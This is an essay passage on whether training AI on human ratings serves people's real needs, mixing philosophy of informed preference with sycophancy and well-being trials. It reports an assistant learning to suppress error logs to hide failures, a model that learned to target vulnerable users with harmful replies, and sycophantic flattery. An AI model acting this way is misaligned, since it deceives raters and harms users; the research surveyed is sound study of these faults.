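If raters see everything that matters and are noisily rational, unlimited comparisons reveal how much they value each course of events relative to any other. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study raters who see only part of what matters. They assume that a rater forms a belief about the hidden part and rates based on that belief, so training favours whatever looks best to the rater.

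In an example from Lang and colleagues, an assistant installs software and a rater reads a log of what it did. The assistant can suppress error messages during the installation. If raters usually assume that a log without errors means nothing went wrong, the assistant learns to hide its failures. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The other fault they describe, overjustification, is wasting effort on looking good, like a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next week's. They prove that if training on ratings from people who saw only part of what happened leads an assistant away from the best behaviour, the assistant will show at least one of these faults.

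A system may be unable to work out what a rater needs even if it allows for what the rater can't see. Suppose an assistant tells Tom that a recipe is safe with his tablets, and he thinks there is an 80% chance that it has checked. His rating reflects the average, 0.8 × (value if it checked) + 0.2 × (value if it didn't). That average would be 3 if he valued a checked answer at 5 and an unchecked one at −5, but also if he valued both at 3 and didn't care whether the assistant checked. More ratings of such replies wouldn't show which is true of Tom, even if the system knew he put the chance at 80%.

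Lang and colleagues work out exactly when this ambiguity disappears. It can disappear if the value of a sequence of events is the sum of the values of its steps, and other comparisons determine those values. Small errors about what the rater believes then cause only small errors in the result, which is more encouraging than Skalse and Abate's finding about discount rates. In four simulated cases, the ordinary method never found the best behaviour. A system that allowed for the rater's limited view found it in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those to luck.

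With needs, much of what the rater can't see hasn't happened yet, because Tom rates a recipe before he cooks it.

### Reasons that a single number leaves out

All these methods treat preferences as something a person already has. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct preferences from reasons, using concepts such as health, beauty or honesty, which both describe and judge a thing. They suggest modelling a decision in three stages. The person evaluates the options under each concept separately, weighs those judgements against each other as far as they can, and then decides, which is the only stage a rating records.

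Two widowers might both give a short recipe eight out of ten. One wants to spend less time standing up, and the other can't bear the long recipes because his wife used to read them aloud. If a neighbour offers to cook for them, the first may be delighted, while the second may miss having someone to cook for. A system that had only their ratings would have no reason to expect them to react differently.

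Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, found similar differences in what people mean by truthfulness. They studied written answers from 1,500 people in 75 countries about how an AI system should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, made by 49%, but some of these people wanted sources, some expert opinion and some unpopular views. The answers averaged only about 40 words, and two people coding the same answers agreed only moderately, so the exact percentage is uncertain. The differences in meaning are still plain from what people wrote.

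Sometimes people can't weigh their reasons against each other. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine someone choosing between a democratic country where they risk severe poverty and a secure one without political freedom. The person may prefer neither country without considering them equally good. A single scale can't represent this, because two options must either get the same score or have one score higher than the other.

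Engineers could reply that a large reward model reads the whole conversation and may form concepts like these on its own. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues partly agree, because language models seem to learn much of the meaning of such words from text. They also accept single scores for narrow tasks where people are willing to trade one value against another. Tom can probably trade speed against flavour, but he may have no settled view on how much peace and quiet he would give up for a friend's company.

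### What more data can fix

More ratings reduce the random error in an estimate of how often Tom picks the short reply, but they don't add information about why he picks it. If he picks it 73 times out of 100, his long-run rate is probably between 64% and 82%. If he picks it 7,300 times out of 10,000, the rate is probably between 72% and 74%.

Other kinds of evidence can do more, although each still needs an assumption from somewhere else.

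| What the record mixes together | Evidence that could help separate it | What someone still has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs and values | Tom's own estimate of the odds, or his choice after someone corrects it | That he answers honestly and that his values stay the same |
| Goals and mistakes | Decisions he took time over | Which mistakes people tend to make |
| Different people's preferences | Who each rater is and how much each stands to gain | How to weigh one person's gain against another's loss |
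| What happened and what the rater saw | Logs of what the assistant did, and later results | What the rater believed about anything still hidden |
| Several reasons | Explanations in Tom's own words | How to trade his values off when he hasn't done so |

These assumptions are most reasonable for familiar choices with quick and visible results, where the stakes are much the same for everyone. When Tom chooses between two omelette recipes, he knows what both will taste like, he will find out within the hour if he was wrong, and a bad omelette matters about as much to him as to anyone else. By contrast, with the medicine review, he doesn't know the odds, he would wait weeks to see a result, and he has far more to gain than most of the people whose ratings train the assistant.

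## Whether a fully informed choice would show the need

Tom turns down a medicine review because he thinks it is almost useless. A defender of preference learning can reply that his information is at fault, not his preferences, and that he would go if he knew the real odds. Philosophers use the term "informed preference" for what a person would want if they knew the relevant facts and reasoned well. If a need is simply whatever a person would choose for themselves in that state, then a machine that learned to predict informed choices would also be learning what people need, and better models of human error would steadily improve its predictions.

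The strongest defence of preference learning is that a fully informed choice would show what a person needs. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, traces this idea to John Stuart Mill, who held that if someone fully acquainted with two options prefers one, moral considerations aside, that option does more for their well-being. Henry Sidgwick, Richard Brandt and John Rawls later developed versions of it. The idea explains why people can get what they want and be no better off. In Sobel's example, a woman desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible.

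### Railton's ideal adviser

Peter Railton worked out a careful version of this idea in his 1986 article "Moral Realism". He imagines giving an actual person, A, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, along with full knowledge of his body, mind, history and circumstances. Railton calls this idealized person A+. The blog post *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) explains that Railton asks what A+ would want A to seek if A+ were in A's actual position, not what A+ wants for himself.

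Tom+ already knows what the tablets do, so he has no use for a review. If we asked Tom+ what he wanted for himself, we would wrongly conclude that Tom doesn't need one. But Tom+ would want Tom, who doesn't know what they do, to have one.

In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that AI should pursue what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, which he called coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). A commenter on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a LessWrong essay, describes how a machine might approximate a fully informed adviser. It would model how a person makes decisions, separate their values from their beliefs, replace the beliefs with its own more accurate ones and run the model again. If a man was about to drink bleach because he thought it was water, the second run would show him choosing water. The method needs a way to tell beliefs from values, which choices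 alone can't provide.

David Enoch asks why anyone who thinks things are good because people want them should care about improved desires, such as those people would have if fully informed. People put fresh batteries in a watch because there is a correct time for it to show. If the watch determined the time, a flat battery wouldn't matter. Enoch suspects that philosophers improve people's desires because they likewise already believe in a right answer that doesn't depend on desire. Sobel replies that people need the information simply so that their preferences are about what the options are really like. Someone who wants to know their favourite ice cream should rinse away the toothpaste first, even though only their own taste decides the answer.

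Sobel's reply works for ice cream. But whether Tom needs a review depends on what the review would do for him. For needs, an informed choice is more like the watch, because it can be excellent evidence but doesn't make the answer true.

### Gabriel's six targets

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, separates six things that people might mean when they say AI should be aligned with somebody.

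| Target | What the assistant does | With Tom's request for a recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What he tells it to do | Gives any quick recipe for one |
| Expressed intentions | What he means | Gives one he can cook tonight |
| Revealed preferences | What his behaviour suggests he prefers | Keeps it short and asks nothing |
| Informed preferences | What he would want if informed and rational | Suggests a medicine review as well |
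| Interest or well-being | What is best for him, objectively | Also encourages him to eat with other people |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as he or society sees it | Weighs his good against his right to be left alone |

Gabriel objects to revealed preferences partly because people often prefer things that harm them. Informed preferences remove many of those mistakes, but somebody has to design the filter that turns actual preferences into informed ones, so the machine no longer learns only from what it observes. Even a perfect filter would correct only mistakes of fact and reasoning. As Gabriel notes, David Hume thought that a person could know the facts, reason well and still have any aim, including harming themselves. Some philosophers answer that reason also rules out worthless aims, such as giving up health and friends to count blades of grass, but they disagree about which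 aims are worthless.

Gabriel thinks there is less disagreement about people's interests, since most accounts of well-being include health, nutrition and social relationships. But one person's interests may conflict with another's, so he instead favours principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair. Tom's dinners affect few other people, so such conflicts matter less for him than whether his informed preferences differ from his interests.

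If Tom cares about eating, his fully informed choice matches his need for the medicine review, because he lacks only one fact and would choose the review once he had it. The man who is indifferent to food would stay at home even if he knew the odds, so his fully informed choice would not show his need.

Company is a harder case, because Tom isn't missing a fact of that kind. He knows what it is like to eat with someone, and he knows that the neighbours would welcome him. He may be wrong about how he would feel after a month of shared suppers, and Tom+ would know the answer. But if Tom would enjoy them only because the month had changed him, it isn't obvious whether Tom+ should go by Tom's current tastes or his later ones.

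### Whether there is a single informed viewpoint

Sobel was much more critical of the whole approach in an earlier paper, *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), where he called it unworkable. One difficulty is that an adviser comparing whole ways of living has to know what living each one is like. If he lives through them in turn, the order may affect his verdict, and if he forgets each one before starting the next, he can't compare them. He might also become so used to perfection that he thinks his ordinary self would be better off dead.

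The LessWrong commenter answers that a machine could model Tom's possible lives without living any of them, so it would have nothing to forget. It could also score each life by how Tom would experience it, instead of by how far it fell short of the adviser's own. The commenter is less sure how to compare lives that change what a person wants. He says that if he took heroin, he would think taking it was an excellent idea, but he doesn't want an adviser to count that in heroin's favour. So he suggests judging future lives by the person's current values.

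That deals with heroin but creates a problem for Tom, whose current values include being left alone at dinner. If the adviser goes by what Tom wants now, it will tell him to keep eating alone. If it goes by what he would want after a year of company, it needs a reason to trust that later Tom but not the later addict. The obvious reason is that company would do him good and heroin wouldn't, but that assumes the judgement about his welfare that the adviser was supposed to supply.

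Connie Rosati criticized the idea of an ideal adviser on different grounds in 1995. Norlin (1995), reviewing her article, describes two objections. The first is that the adviser may not care about the same things as the person, who then has no reason to listen. For example, to grasp how much a tactless woman hurts her friends, her adviser needs an empathy that she lacks. She may be no more moved by his wishes than someone who hates chocolate would be by the wishes of an imaginary chocolate-lover. Rosati also doubts that such an adviser could exist. Someone who could fully appreciate both a life of sympathy and a life of determined insensitivity would have to be so adaptable that he would have no personality of his own on which to base a preference.

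Norlin thinks she shows that such a being is hard to imagine, not that it is impossible. He adds that her arguments apply only if "fully informed" means knowing everything about one's options, not just everything one is capable of knowing. The weaker standard would be enough for the medicine review, which Tom could understand in five minutes.

The philosopher L. A. Paul raises a related difficulty in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Some experiences teach people things they couldn't have learned any other way, and also change what they care about. Paul's best-known example is having a first child. People can't know beforehand what it will be like for them, and becoming a parent may change their priorities. She suggests that people facing such a choice ask whether they want to discover who they will become.

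Losing his wife may have changed Tom in this way, so his memories of dinner with her may be a poor guide to dinner with anyone else. But he can have one supper with a neighbour and never go back, whereas parents can't try out a child. Paul's point would apply more strongly if Tom were deciding whether to sell his house and move in with his sister.

### Preferences that shrink to fit

Tom may have stopped wanting company because none was available. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) describes adaptive preferences, which shrink or shift to fit poor circumstances. The title comes from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster thought preferences usually adapt this way without the person noticing, and he distinguished this from deliberately training oneself to want less.

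Amartya Sen applied the idea to poverty. In a passage that Gabriel quotes, he writes that people who have had little opportunity and little hope may be "more easily reconciled to deprivations" than those who grew up with more. Martha Nussbaum argued from similar cases among poor women in India that governments should secure certain central opportunities, including health and the company of others, for everyone, even people who have learned not to ask for them.

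More information won't necessarily undo this kind of change, because Tom+ starts from what Tom cares about. But a preference isn't suspect just because it fits someone's circumstances. A man with bad knees may give up hill-walking for fishing and be perfectly happy. Tom's ratings would look the same whether he is like this man or like the fox.

Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), argues that a suspect preference is a reason to talk to the person, not permission to overrule them. By suspect preferences she means those that are inconsistent with basic flourishing, that people formed in conditions bad for it, and that we would expect to change if conditions improved. She also warns outsiders against assuming that people with such preferences can't think for themselves, because many are making sensible trade-offs. For example, a woman who eats less than her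 husband may know exactly what she is giving up but depend on his goodwill.

If Tom's sister followed Khader's advice, she would ask why he won't go to the lunch club. He might say that he can't follow a conversation in a noisy room. She would then know that his refusals were about noise, and that he might welcome one guest at his own table. Her Thursday dinners could also show whether he starts to look forward to company once he has some. A chat assistant could have the same conversation, but a thumbs up at the end would mostly record whether Tom liked being asked.

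### When the assistant changes what people want

An assistant that talks to Tom every evening will probably influence him, even if nobody intends it to. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a range of laboratory studies have found that talking to AI systems measurably changes people's beliefs, and the latest research suggests that longer and more personal interactions are more persuasive. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of "preference laundering", in which a system gradually shifts a user's wishes towards its own objectives and then appears to serve the user by fulfilling them. If an assistant made solitary evenings so pleasant that Tom stopped thinking of his friends, it could later satisfy a preference for solitary evenings that it had helped create.

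*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state, θ, which includes whatever affects their judgement, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. Each θ has its own reward function, and the machine's actions can change θ as well as the world. The same action can therefore score differently under different values of θ, and someone has to decide which score counts.

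In their example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. In his natural state, Bob scores doing nothing at 10 and a conspiracy theory at −100. Seeing one makes him a believer, who scores doing nothing at −100 and another theory at 100. If the system then does nothing for a turn, he returns to his natural state. The totals over three turns depend on whether the natural Bob or the believer does the scoring.

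| Who scores each turn | Doing nothing throughout | Showing theories throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is at that moment | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 |
| Bob as he was at the start | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 |

Carroll and colleagues think that recommendation systems trained on clicks resemble the top row. They compare standard RLHF to the middle row, because raters judge a reply after it may have persuaded them. Scoring by what Bob valued at the start protects him here, but it would have kept him a believer if he had started as one.

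Planning fewer steps ahead sometimes helps. Over two turns, making Bob a believer scores −100 + 100 = 0, which is worse than the 20 for leaving him alone. But a system that plans only one step ahead may choose clickbait, because it counts the immediate click but not the later loss of trust.

Carroll and colleagues then tell a different story with the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and doesn't want an AI trainer to nudge her. Once it has nudged her into exercising, she is glad and wants it to do so again. Many people would like the system to leave Bob alone and nudge Diana, but any rule that uses only the numbers must treat them alike. A more detailed description might distinguish the two cases, though Carroll and colleagues doubt that engineers could capture everything relevant in practice. The cases differ largely in how Diana's and Bob's lives go, such as whether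 she sleeps better or he falls out with his family.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose scores count, and each either encourages undesirable influence in some cases or is too cautious to be useful. The most cautious rule lets the system act only if every version of the person would rate the result at least as highly as doing nothing. It protects Bob but leaves Diana on the sofa. Informed preference corresponds to a rule that trusts one privileged version of the person. Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could be put in the right state of mind to reveal such a preference, and mention that Roderick Firth's ideal observer would have to be omniscient.

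The examples are deliberately simple, but experiments with language models have produced a similar problem. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) describes training a model on feedback from simulated users, as few as 2% of whom rewarded harmful replies. In a therapy setting, the model learned to recognise those users from earlier messages and behaved harmfully only with them, using what it had learned about each person to get good ratings.

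### Constructive Alignment

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) start from the view that AI inevitably influences what people want, so designers should govern that influence. They treat preferences as layered, from passing urges through practical goals to a person's identity and values. Tom, for example, could want an omelette now and still think of himself as a man who cooks for other people. They also treat preferences as changing over time and partly constructed through interaction.

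Their system would try to improve a person's well-being, which they define to include objective flourishing as well as satisfied preferences. It would have to do so within five constraints:

- It shouldn't set a person's layers of preference against one another.
- The person should endorse the course of events when looking back.
- It should change their preferences only so much, and only so fast.
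- It shouldn't make their factual beliefs less accurate.
- When it is unsure what they want, it should keep their options open.

The second has the same weakness as letting Bob judge at the end, since a system could produce the endorsement it needs, so much depends on the third. Kanwal and Tran measure how far a person's expected preferences differ from what they would have been under some baseline. They cap both the difference at any one moment and the total over time.

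Suppose Tom's wish for company would stay at 2 out of 10 without the assistant, and the assistant's suggestions raise it to 3 permanently. The weekly difference of 1 adds up to 52 over a year. Persuasion that shifted his wish by 5 points for only a fortnight would add up to 10. The cap on the total therefore penalises a lasting recovery more than a brief manipulation, although the other cap might stop the manipulation.

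A different baseline could fix this. Kanwal and Tran suggest that an educational system might be compared with a human tutor, and for Tom the baseline could be what a good friend would have brought about. But whoever chose that baseline would already have decided that company was good for him. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that no intervention is a poor baseline when people's existing preferences are harming them, as in addiction. They leave the baseline and the limits for others to set, and present the proposal as a sketch, without experiments.

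### Acting on a need that someone denies

Suppose Tom has heard good evidence that he needs company and still says no. Interfering with his choice for his own good would be paternalism. Mill argued that people should be free to do as they wish unless they harm others, partly because they usually know their own circumstances best. An assistant with millions of users could also repeat the same mistake with many of them. And people can resent being managed even when the manager is right. In Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's study of what people wanted from AI, 18% opposed systems that try to influence users, and many of them wanted to make their own decisions.

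Mill allowed an exception. If a man is about to cross an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, someone may pull him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. Once he knows the danger, the choice is usually his. The exception covers the medicine review, since telling Tom about his tablets helps him get something he already wants, but it doesn't cover company if he understands what he is turning down.

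Nussbaum's answer is to secure opportunities without forcing anyone to use them. Tom should have somewhere to go for dinner, but he may stay at home. Another answer is to rely on what people have asked for in advance, but Carroll and colleagues show that earlier and later requests can conflict. Alice, who has health problems, tells her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to ignore that instruction and order her a burger. Whichever request the assistant follows, it goes against one that she sincerely made.

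An assistant that supplies a recipe for one every night also shapes how Tom lives, so there is no neutral alternative to intervention. Some people defend intervention on this ground, but it doesn't make every kind of influence equally acceptable. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026) suggests that influence may be acceptable when it serves the user's own goals, is transparent and leaves room for an informed refusal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would look to the assistant's role, and have the people the assistant affects negotiate the standards for that role. For example, most people expect a pharmacist to warn them about their tablets but not to arrange their social lives.

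On any of these views, the assistant may tell Tom that his tablets could be making his food less enjoyable, even if he gives the reply a thumbs down. It may also ask whether he would like to have his sister round. It must not withhold the omelette recipe until he rings her, and if he says no, it shouldn't ask again every night.

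## Whether the answers people rate highly help them

Suppose Tom gives a thumbs down to the reply that mentions his tablets, but rings the pharmacist anyway and is soon eating properly again. The reply helped him although he disliked it. To find out how often this happens, researchers have to measure both what people think of an answer at the time and how much their lives improve afterwards. They also need a comparison group, because some people would have improved without the answer. Several recent trials have done all of this or come close.

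### Flattering advice after a quarrel

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to flatter people or agree with them too readily. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how common it is by giving 11 leading models thousands of requests for advice. The models endorsed what the person had done 49% more often than human advisers did. Some requests came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The team picked 2,000 posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of them. One person had left rubbish hanging from a tree in a park without bins. According to O'Brien (2026), in *AI is so sycophantic there’s a Reddit channel called ‘AITA’*, ChatGPT blamed the park and called the person "commendable" for having looked for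 a bin.

The team then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. A 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues had reported two of them, with 1,604 people. In the most realistic of the three, 800 people discussed a past conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers had set up the chatbot to either endorse or disapprove of what the person had done. The endorsing version took people's side about as often as leading commercial models do.

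People rated the flattering chatbot's replies about 9% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to use it again. They also felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise mend the relationship. The effects on judgement were larger in the other two experiments, where people only imagined being in a quarrel. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattering ones.

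How right people felt did not detectably depend on whether the reply had a warmer or more neutral tone, or on whether the researchers said a person or an AI had written it. People did rate the supposedly human replies higher. The flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may explain some of their effect. Participants often described the flattering chatbot as "objective" or "fair".

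These experiments measured what people intended to do, not whether they benefited. Nobody checked whether they made up with their friends. Reddit users had judged who was at fault in the imagined quarrels, but nobody judged the real quarrels people brought to the live chats, and some of those people may have been right to stand firm. The experiments also compared flattery only with disapproval, because people tended to take neutral replies as approval. We therefore can't tell how much people were drawn to flattery and how much they were put off by criticism.

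Still, this could harm Tom. Suppose he snaps at his sister for mentioning the lunch club again, then tells the assistant about it. He would probably give a thumbs up to a reply saying he has every right to be left alone. If the reply also made him less likely to ring her, he could lose his Thursday dinners.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a longer trial that did include neutral replies. Researchers randomly assigned 1,400 American adults to flattering, challenging or neutral AI, or to no AI. Those with an AI discussed personal problems with it 12 times over three weeks. As the title says, the flattering version made dealing with other people feel harder and less satisfying.

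### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In the first of two accounts it published of the update, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

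The second account, three days later, described the training. Besides rewarding the model for thumbs-up ratings, OpenAI had changed how it used memory and recent data. Each change had looked like an improvement on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI still thought the ratings were often useful, since a thumbs down usually means something went wrong. Because OpenAI changed several things at once, its account can't show how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

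Before OpenAI released the update, its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers, who spend a lot of time talking to each new model before release, said that it felt slightly off. Their worries were partly about tone and style, and OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later called that the wrong decision. In this case, the testers' impressions were a better guide than the users' ratings, even though the testers couldn't measure what bothered them.

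OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, let more users try models before release, and block a launch over bad behaviour even when user tests looked good. It also said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, which should be harder to win with flattery than an immediate thumbs up but is still a measure of what people like. Neither account includes a measurement of whether users were better or worse off.

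O'Brien reports that none of the companies commented directly on Cheng and colleagues' results when they appeared in *Science* in March 2026, though Anthropic and OpenAI pointed to their recent work on reducing sycophancy. Staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), which acknowledges that the preferences models learn don't necessarily match what helps people flourish.

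The problem remained in at least one smaller model as of November 2026. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested GPT-5.4-mini without special instructions. On one set of survey questions, it agreed with the user's stated view 71.7% of the time. On another set, which had correct answers, its accuracy was 59.6% when a simulated user kept pressing it to change its mind.

### Whether people reward accuracy

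Naveed and Fain found that the second figure depended heavily on the instructions. Under pressure, the model scored 81.9% when they told it to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful, and 8.7% when they told it to put agreement first.

Two studies then tested four versions of the model on people: accurate, ordinary, mildly flattering and very flattering. In one, 200 people discussed policies such as a four-day working week. In the other, 198 people drafted two emails, one complaining about the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbours, and revised them with the model's feedback. People found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others. But the finished emails scored about the same whichever version had helped, when another AI model graded them on the scale of a standard English test.

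People didn't rate the more flattering versions significantly higher than the ordinary one, but removing flattery lowered approval. Only about 50 people used each version, so the studies could have missed small differences. The accuracy scores also came from separate test questions, so we can't conclude that participants preferred wrong replies.

There is a little direct evidence on that point. In the survey answers that Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed, people asked for truthfulness more often than for anything else. The researchers also checked 50 conversations from the same data set between people and AI models. Twelve replies made factual claims, and nine of those replies contained at least one mistake. In two cases, the user had chosen the reply with the most mistakes.

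Two cases are far too few to show how often this happens, and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale don't show that those two users had asked for truthfulness. But someone could sincerely want the truth and still choose the wrong answer, because people can't mark down an error they don't notice. One user, an expert on Italian comics, kept testing the model until they caught it making something up. Another dismissed correct answers about the safety of COVID vaccines as propaganda. Tom can judge an omelette recipe the way the comics expert judged the model's answers, but he can't check a list of side effects from memory.

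### Advice that people followed

Advice can fail people by telling them what they want to hear, but even sound advice might do them no good. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested this with 2,302 adults chosen to represent the British population. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) report that most of them spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, while a control group talked to it about their hobbies. Two to three weeks later, the researchers asked everyone whether they had followed any advice and how they were doing.

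Of those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. People were no less likely to follow advice when more was at stake. Even among those with the most severe problems, 62% said they had done so.

Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed their problems felt slightly worse than those who had discussed hobbies, but by the follow-up there was no detectable difference. Both groups also gave similar answers when the researchers asked whether the advice they followed had made them feel better.

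People who followed the advice ended up with better well-being than people who didn't, but the difference was at least as large in the hobby group. Perhaps acting on almost any suggestion does people good, or perhaps people who are ready to make changes both follow advice and feel better. Luettgau and colleagues couldn't separate these explanations, because researchers can't randomly assign people to follow advice.

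The researchers did randomly vary whether the chatbot had personal information. For half of those discussing a problem, it had their age and other details, their questionnaire answers and what they had written about the problem. This raised the share who followed the advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. People whose chatbot had this information also had slightly better well-being at the follow-up than those whose chatbot did not. But they were no better off than the hobby group, so the information may only have offset a small harm from talking about problems.

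Advice about personal problems could still have helped some people a lot. The difference between the two groups' well-being scores at follow-up in the trial was probably between −0.07 and 0.04. Suppose one person in 20 had an unnoticed problem like Tom's, and good advice raised that person's score by 0.6. The average would then rise by only 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03, which is inside that range. Trials like this are good at detecting small benefits to nearly everyone, but they can miss large benefits to a few people with particular needs.

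The trial also tested only one conversation per person, most participants had fairly minor problems, and it relied on their own reports that they had followed the advice. The control group talked to a chatbot as well, so the trial can't show whether either kind of conversation was better than none. The trial's chatbot was also safer than an ordinary one because a filter removed harmful advice before anyone saw it, although this affected only about one message in 1,100.

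### Warm chatbots over four weeks

Tom uses his assistant every evening, so the trial closest to his situation lasted a month. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday. They made five versions of the same model by adjusting the numbers inside it. The warmest joked, expressed feelings and tried to form a relationship with the user, while the coldest was formal and distant. The researchers also randomly assigned people to talk about either emotional matters or British politics, and to use a chatbot that either could or couldn't remember earlier conversations.

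After each session, people rated how engaging the chatbot was from 0 to 100. In the first session, they rated the warm versions 11 points higher than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap was about 4 points, because ratings of the warm versions had fallen by 0.17 points a session while ratings of the cold ones had risen by 0.19. If these trends had continued, the gap would have closed after about 12 more sessions. A developer who collected ratings only from first conversations would have greatly overestimated how much more engaging people would find the warm versions later on.

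Warm chatbots slightly improved people's mood right after a conversation, but this effect faded. After a month, people who had used the warm versions were no better off than those who had used the cold ones in emotional health (depression, anxiety and general well-being) or social health (loneliness and contact with others).

But they had become more attached. They were sadder when conversations ended and more eager to seek AI companionship in future, even though they felt less understood by the chatbot than at first. Across all versions, 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the warm versions produced one extra person with this pattern for every 23 who used them. So if Tom came back to his assistant every evening, that alone wouldn't show that it was doing him good.

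In two comparisons, people's ratings of helpfulness were closer to the measured results than their first ratings of how engaging the chatbot was. People found warm chatbots more engaging and likeable but didn't rate them as more helpful, and warmth brought no measurable benefit. People also liked emotional conversations more than political ones at first. But over the month they rated the emotional conversations about 4 points less helpful, and those who had them ended with slightly worse emotional health. This is only a pattern in group averages, but it suggests that developers would do better to ask people whether a reply helped than to ask whether they liked it or to rely on a thumbs up, which could mean either.

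Everyone in this trial used some version of the chatbot, so the random comparisons don't show whether a month of conversation was better than none. Kirk and colleagues did compare the participants with 1,506 people in a separate study who had a single conversation. People who had talked about politics for a month had better emotional health than the single-conversation group, but people who had talked about their emotions didn't. The researchers hadn't randomly assigned people to the two studies, so other differences between the groups could explain this.

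### Two trials in which people improved

Some chatbots seem to help people. Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné (2026), in *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?*, tested one on 254 adults in the United States and Britain who had been through a breakup. Half had one conversation with it, usually about 20 minutes long, and the rest only filled in surveys. A week later, the chatbot group's score on a 16-question scale of distress had fallen by 9.2 points on average, compared with 3.7 in the survey group. After a month, the falls were 9.8 and 7.3, so the survey group had made up more than half of the difference.

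The chatbot was meant to find a painful belief, such as "I was abandoned because I am not enough", and question it. Menzel and colleagues expected a language model trained on people's preferences to agree with the user instead. So they used a second call to the model to review recent messages and check whether the chatbot had identified a belief, challenged it and got the person to consider another explanation. The benefit therefore came from a system designed to counter the model's expected tendency to agree.

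The trial's results are weakened because a third of the participants didn't complete the survey after a week, and people in the control group knew they hadn't received any help. The trial is also better evidence that a chatbot can help people than that they can tell when it has helped them. After a week, 84.8% of the chatbot group felt at least a little better, but so did 68.5% of the control group. If everyone who improved after using the chatbot had given it a thumbs up, roughly four in five of those ratings (68.5/84.8) would probably have come from people who would have improved without it.

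In the other trial, what people said about an app broadly matched what the researchers measured. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, gave half of 486 American students an app called Flourish for six weeks, while the rest waited. A chatbot in the app asks users how they are feeling, talks it over with them and suggests something to do, such as going for a walk or paying someone a compliment. Students with the app reported more positive feelings by the end, and their loneliness fell faster. When the researchers asked about using the app, 58% mentioned, without being prompted, that their well-being had improved.

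The gains were small, and the app had no detectable effect on depression, anxiety or stress. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes the app, and a third owns shares in the company. The students on the waiting list had no other app to use, so some of the gains may have come from just taking part in something. The students gave their verdict after six weeks of use, which is very different from rating a reply a few seconds after reading it. Their verdict matches the measured gains for the group as a whole, which doesn't show that the most enthusiastic students gained the most.

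### When a rating is good evidence of benefit

According to Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, training on preferences works well when people can judge success immediately, such as when they want a clear explanation or working code. It works less well for relationships, hard decisions and long-term goals, where a reply that pleases someone may not help them.

That fits most of the trials, but speed isn't the only thing that matters. People also have to know what problem they are trying to solve and be able to tell whether it has gone away. Someone who is miserable after a breakup knows it, and can usually tell a week later whether they feel better, but a person who has behaved badly in a quarrel may not think there is anything to put right.

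| What the person needs | Whether they know about the problem | When they could see a result |
|---|---|---|
| A supper they can cook tonight | Yes | Within an hour |
| Relief after a breakup | Yes | Within days |
| To apologise after a quarrel | Often not | When the other person responds |
| Company at dinner | Perhaps not | After weeks or months of shared meals |
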